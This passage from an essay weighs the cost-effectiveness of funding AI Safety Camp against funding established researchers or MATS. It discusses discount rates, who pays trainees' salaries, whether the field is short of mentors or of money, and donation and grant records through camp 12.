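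The discount rate matters especially for acceleration. At 20% a year, a ten-year career that starts today is worth a quarter more than the same career starting next year, so bringing five people forward by a year each is worth as much as one additional researcher who starts today. Without a discount, moving the same ten years of work forward would be worth nothing. The Center applies the discount because early work has more influence on a small, fast-growing field, and it considers even 30% plausible. It acknowledges the opposite view, that the most useful safety research may have to wait for more advanced AI systems. At the Center's 20% rate, a year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, which is a good reason to prefer people who are nearly ready to start. Someone who thought each later year worth 20% more would value a year of research today at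 less than a quarter of a year done eight years from now, and would have little reason to pay for acceleration.

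## What does the estimate imply for funding the training of researchers?

Holton and Yagudin use their estimate to compare two options for a funder: paying an existing researcher about $80,000 to work for a year, or spending about $40,000 to create a new one. They do not show how they derived the $40,000, which is above their headline range. Their formula gives that figure for the $300,000 budget at a conversion rate of 7.5%, the middle of their range for that rate. At the same rate, the $60,000 budget gives $8,000.

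A new researcher may work for many years, so the choice depends mostly on who pays their salary.

### Who pays afterwards?

Suppose a new researcher works for five years at $80,000 a year and is as good as the researchers the funder already supports. If a university or a company pays the salary, the funder spends only the $40,000 for training, or $8,000 per year of research. Holton and Yagudin describe the later work as "free" to the funder. If the funder also pays the salary, it spends $440,000, or $88,000 per year of research. The same money would pay an existing researcher for five and a half years, so the new researcher would have to be 10% better to justify the spending on training.

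Many careers will fall somewhere in between:

**Cost per year of research = $40,000 / 5 + $80,000 × (share of the salary that the funder pays)**

This comes to $80,000 when others pay a tenth of the salary. So if the newcomer is as good as an existing researcher, six months of outside salary in five years is enough to break even. But newcomers are usually less productive at first. If one produces half as much as an established researcher, others have to pay 60% of the salary, or three years out of five, to break even. That threshold changes little with the cost of creating the researcher. It is 53% if the cost is $12,000 and 65% if it is $60,000.

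Donors seem to pay much of the salary in practice. Ryan Kidd wrote in the comments on the report that 63% of past MATS scholars had applied for grants to continue as independent researchers straight after the programme, and that 85% of those applicants had received one. In its appeal for camp 11, AI Safety Camp counted 43 alumni jobs in AI safety, but the list includes only one job each at DeepMind and OpenAI and one contract at Anthropic. Many of the other employers rely on donations. For example, GovAI, the Center on Long-Term Risk and Timaeus are among the grantees in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

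The large AI companies can best afford to take over a researcher's salary, but the camp's organisers consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and have serious concerns about its competitors. A funder who agrees cannot count work at those companies as safety research that someone else pays for. Independent researchers are losing one source of support because the LTFF's managers have decided to step back and close the fund, although EA Funds has launched a new one.

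When the same funder pays, the newcomer's project also takes money from another project. The newcomer's value then depends on how much better their project is than the one that loses its grant. Holton and Yagudin had compared it with the next most valuable project, but Holton agreed with a commenter who said this was wrong. If a funder can afford six projects and the newcomer proposes a better one than any of them, the weakest of the six loses its grant. New researchers are therefore worth most to a funder whose weakest grants are poor, and much less to one that already turns away excellent proposals.

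### What is the field short of?

Holton guessed that producing more researchers does more for the field than giving established ones more money. New researchers can help with existing projects, and some bring in money from companies or governments. He and Yagudin tentatively rated creating researchers through the camp as slightly more valuable than funding a typical project. They said a funder short of money may do better to support established researchers, while one with more money than promising projects should create new ones. Their conclusion could also change if someone assessed the new researchers' quality.

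Holton and Arb Research could not tell whether AI safety was short of researchers or short of money to pay them. Nobody had funding to work on many of the field's open questions, but either shortage could explain this.

Kidd called the choice a false equivalence. He thought mentorship was scarcer than money, and expected that moving all of MATS's money to the LTFF to pay more independent researchers would achieve much less. Linda Linsefors was less sure that mentorship was the main constraint, but replied that if it was, both MATS and the camp should get more money. The camp does not depend on the few well-known mentors whose time limits MATS's growth, though she acknowledged that some of its research leads are learning as they go, which can cause problems.

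Two former project leads described their experience in comments on the camp 11 appeal. Tristan Williams thought he had probably been too inexperienced to lead a project at SPAR, another research programme, but the camp judged him largely on his idea. Two members of his team, who had already been interested in AI safety, then made it their focus. Chris Leong attended the camp in 2020, came back as a lead, and then won a place on a technical governance fellowship, though he could not say how much the camp had helped. He also wanted the organisers to filter projects more strictly, because newcomers can't easily judge which ones matter. Linsefors replied that every project already had to explain plausibly how it would help.

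So the camp may turn some junior researchers into people who can lead research, which would ease the shortage Kidd describes. But most participants are team members, who will need jobs where someone can supervise them.

By December 2024, the organisers no longer argued that newcomers were the main shortage. They wrote that there were now many training programmes and that the field's bottlenecks had "shifted to salary funding and org management". People raising money for a training programme have an incentive to call trainees scarce, so this admission is somewhat more credible. Under Holton's conditions, it counts against spending scarce money on new researchers.

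The organisers argued for keeping the camp running in case institutions soon put far more money into AI safety. If the organisers had left for other jobs by then, somebody would have to rebuild the camp from scratch. This is a reasonable case for a small, steady grant, and it does not depend much on what share of this year's participants become AI safety researchers.

More recent evidence mostly supports Kidd. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders on behalf of MATS. He found plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations with money still hired very selectively, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. The interviews were mainly about technical work, and Teichman presents the results as impressions rather than measurements. MATS also has an interest in this finding, since it promotes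 itself partly by offering access to mentors.

Other surveys of the job market suggest the same. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, spoke to hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* and found that they most wanted people able to own and lead work independently. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* describes research management as a substantial bottleneck and adds that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of advertisements and finds that leadership roles most often call for management combined with operations, strategy or policy skills. Advertisements don't show which posts stay empty, though.

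If supervision limits hiring, an additional researcher in Arb's sense may take a post that another good junior would have filled. The field then gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. Teichman also found that employers rely heavily on references from researchers they know, and that some think even a three-month fellowship is too short to show who can work independently. Camp participants work part-time for three months, often under a lead employers have never heard of.

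AI systems may further reduce the value of a new junior. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools, because they notice and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who can judge which research to do. AI models have improved quickly since those interviews, so the change may come early in that period.

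Holton allowed for a three-year delay before new researchers enter the field, so someone who took part in the camp in early 2026 might arrive in 2029, when many junior posts could be gone. People who had learned to choose and scope a project would be better off, and at the camp those are mainly the research leads, whom Arb's formula leaves out.

### What donors did

Since Arb's assessment came out, the camp has received fewer donations on Manifund for each new edition. The sums below come from the transactions on Remmelt Ellen's Manifund page as of late 2026.

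| Edition | Number of donations | Total | Largest donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 10 | 35 | $68,463 | $15,000 |
| Camp 11 | 25 | $45,185 | $20,000 |
| Camp 12 | 5 | $40,290 | $40,000 |

The camp also had other money. Ellen reported that camp 10 cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers' salaries and $76,000 for stipends. The total is well above the $103,000 the organisers had raised over the preceding year, and close to the middle of the budgets Arb used. At a conversion rate of 5 to 10%, 100 participants would yield 5 to 10 additional researchers, at a cost of $19,000 to $38,000 each.

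According to the appeal for camp 11, the organisers could run 25 projects with $40,000 and some savings. With $70,000, they could pay a third organiser and run 35. With $300,000, they could also pay stipends and run 40.

If each project has five team members besides its lead, as in camp 9, and 7.9% of them become additional researchers, raising funding from $40,000 to $70,000 costs about $7,600 per additional researcher. Raising it from $70,000 to $300,000 costs about $116,000 per additional researcher. This assumes stipends do nothing for people who would have taken part anyway, which understates their value. Leong wrote that his stipend had made him less anxious about money and let him concentrate on the project. Williams thought it reasonable to doubt whether stipends make sense, but obvious that the organisers should be paid. Arb's formula divides the whole budget by the number of researchers,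 so it does not show how the cost per additional researcher changes from one donation to the next.

For camp 12, AI Safety Camp set a basic budget of $126,000, which covers salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. A further $54,000 would let the organisers plan further ahead. They did not say how many participants they expected. If there are 100, the number Arb used, the basic budget works out to $12,600 to $25,200 per additional researcher, which is inside the headline range. If there are 130, the number of team members Arb counted at camp 9, it works out to $9,700 to $19,400.

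The largest grant in this period came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose evaluators recommended $200,000 for the camp in 2025. Of this, $110,000 was a promise to match outside donations. Applicants who accepted part of their grant as matching funds got a boost in the evaluation, so the condition doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluators had doubts. According to AI Safety Camp, the fund would have kept any unused matching money for a while and then spent it elsewhere. Donations therefore did bring the camp extra money, but left less for some unknown later project.

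Donors were slow to take up the offer. In January 2026, Ellen asked for $90,000 in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* to claim the rest of the match, and had raised nothing. A $40,000 donation then left $50,000 to claim by the end of March. Only a few small donations followed on Manifund, so most of the $50,000 may have gone unclaimed.

MATS operates on a much larger scale than the camp. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two grants totalling $3,382,029 in June 2024, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,321,550 for research by the winter 2024–25 cohort. Together, these sums would pay for about 30 camps at the cost of camp 10. Courses for beginners have also received large grants. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact in June 2025, and just under $1 million for ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps. The camp's troubles are therefore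 not evidence that large funders had lost interest in training newcomers.

None of these decisions shows which programme is the better use of money. Some reflect views about the camp that have little to do with its cost per researcher. Habryka objected to the quality of its research leads. Austin Chen gave a small donation to camp 11 but hesitated to give more, partly because he disliked the camp's projects to stop or pause AI development. Other donors gave because of those projects, which received $15,000 of the first $20,000 in matched donations. Campaigners may value them even if they produce no researchers.

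Donors also watch one another. Chen said he was mostly relying on what he had read online, and wondered why others were not keener. Another donor's offer depended on others offering about 30 times as much. The camp's strongest endorsements may not be independent either. Its appeals open with praise from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the three evaluators on the track that recommended the whole $200,000. The fund has not said how each of them voted. Evaluators on a different track recommended $289,000 for MATS in the same round, and nothing for the camp. They may have thought less of the camp, or seen that their colleagues were already funding it.
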